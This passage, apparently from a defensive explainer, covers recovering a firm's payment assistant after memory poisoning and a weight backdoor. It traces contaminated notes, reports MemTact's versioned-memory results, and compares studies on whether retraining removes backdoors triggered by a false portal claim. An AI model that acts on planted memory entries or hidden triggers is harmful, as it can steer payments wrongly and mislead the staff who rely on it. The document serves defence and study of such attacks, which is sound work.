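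If the firm has a record of sources, it can trace the other affected entries. It marks the false note, then every entry written in a session that read a marked entry, and repeats this until it finds no more. Suppose the accounts team's assistant writes one note per session, and nobody notices the false one for two months. The team starts 1,500 sessions a month, so it has 3,000 new notes. If 80% of the sessions read the false note, at least 2,400 of the new notes are marked, and restoring the old snapshot would lose at most 600 unmarked notes. If 1% read it, tracing might mark as few as 30, in which case restoring the snapshot would lose 2,970 unmarked notes.

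Many marked notes will be accurate, so the firm could quarantine them and let staff approve the useful ones. It shouldn't rely on telling the assistant to ignore the false note. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) studies stored policies that change which tools an agent uses and in what order, and lists relapse after correction among their effects. Separating memories by role reduced the attack in the paper's tests but didn't eliminate it.

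*Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested MemTact, a system that uses a form of versioned memory. MemTact keeps three separate lists: accepted facts, claims awaiting verification, and a history of replaced facts and rejected claims. When a person changes jobs, for example, the old job moves to the history instead of disappearing. An unconfirmed promotion waits in the second list without changing the accepted facts.

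MemTact left all three lists exactly right in 66.4% of 542 test updates, compared with 63.5% for the best of five existing methods adapted to the same format. About a quarter of the records MemTact wrote to the accepted list didn't belong there. When it should have rejected a claim, it both preserved the existing facts and recorded the rejection in only 54.5% of cases.

Errors can also accumulate, because each update starts from the memory left by the previous one. The tests used a single small model and no attacker, and they measured the quality of updates rather than recovery. They support keeping old versions and suggest that a model shouldn't decide which ones to keep. A snapshot made by ordinary storage software copies everything, including records that the model would have filed wrongly.

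#### Restoring the weights

If the poison entered during the firm's own fine-tuning, the firm can return to the checkpoint from before that month. Before retraining, it needs to remove the traces from sessions that read the false claim and the traces that the poisoned weights produced. If the developer's model was already poisoned, all of the firm's checkpoints are poisoned too, and the firm has to obtain a clean model or try to train the behaviour away.

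Whether further training removes a backdoor seems to depend on how much the trainer knows about it. In the experiments described earlier, Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their language-switching backdoors with examples aimed at that behaviour. The backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in customer-service agents survived training on up to 5,000 clean examples that didn't address the trigger. Souly and colleagues almost erased another backdoor with clean data alone, but they used 100,000 examples.

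The firm's monthly set of 4,000 traces is much closer to the 5,000 examples that failed, so the firm shouldn't expect routine training to remove a backdoor. It has a better option now that the investigation has shown that the claim about the portal triggers the behaviour. It can train on examples in which the assistant reads the claim and checks the contract anyway. But the model might learn to resist only the wording in those examples, and even a reduction to 30% would leave a harmful response in almost one exposure in three.

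A checkpoint that predates the poison is therefore the better starting point if the firm has one. In either case, the firm should repeat the multi-session test before it lets the assistant prepare payments again. The new test should put the portal claim in emails, documents and notes, using wordings the repair training didn't use.
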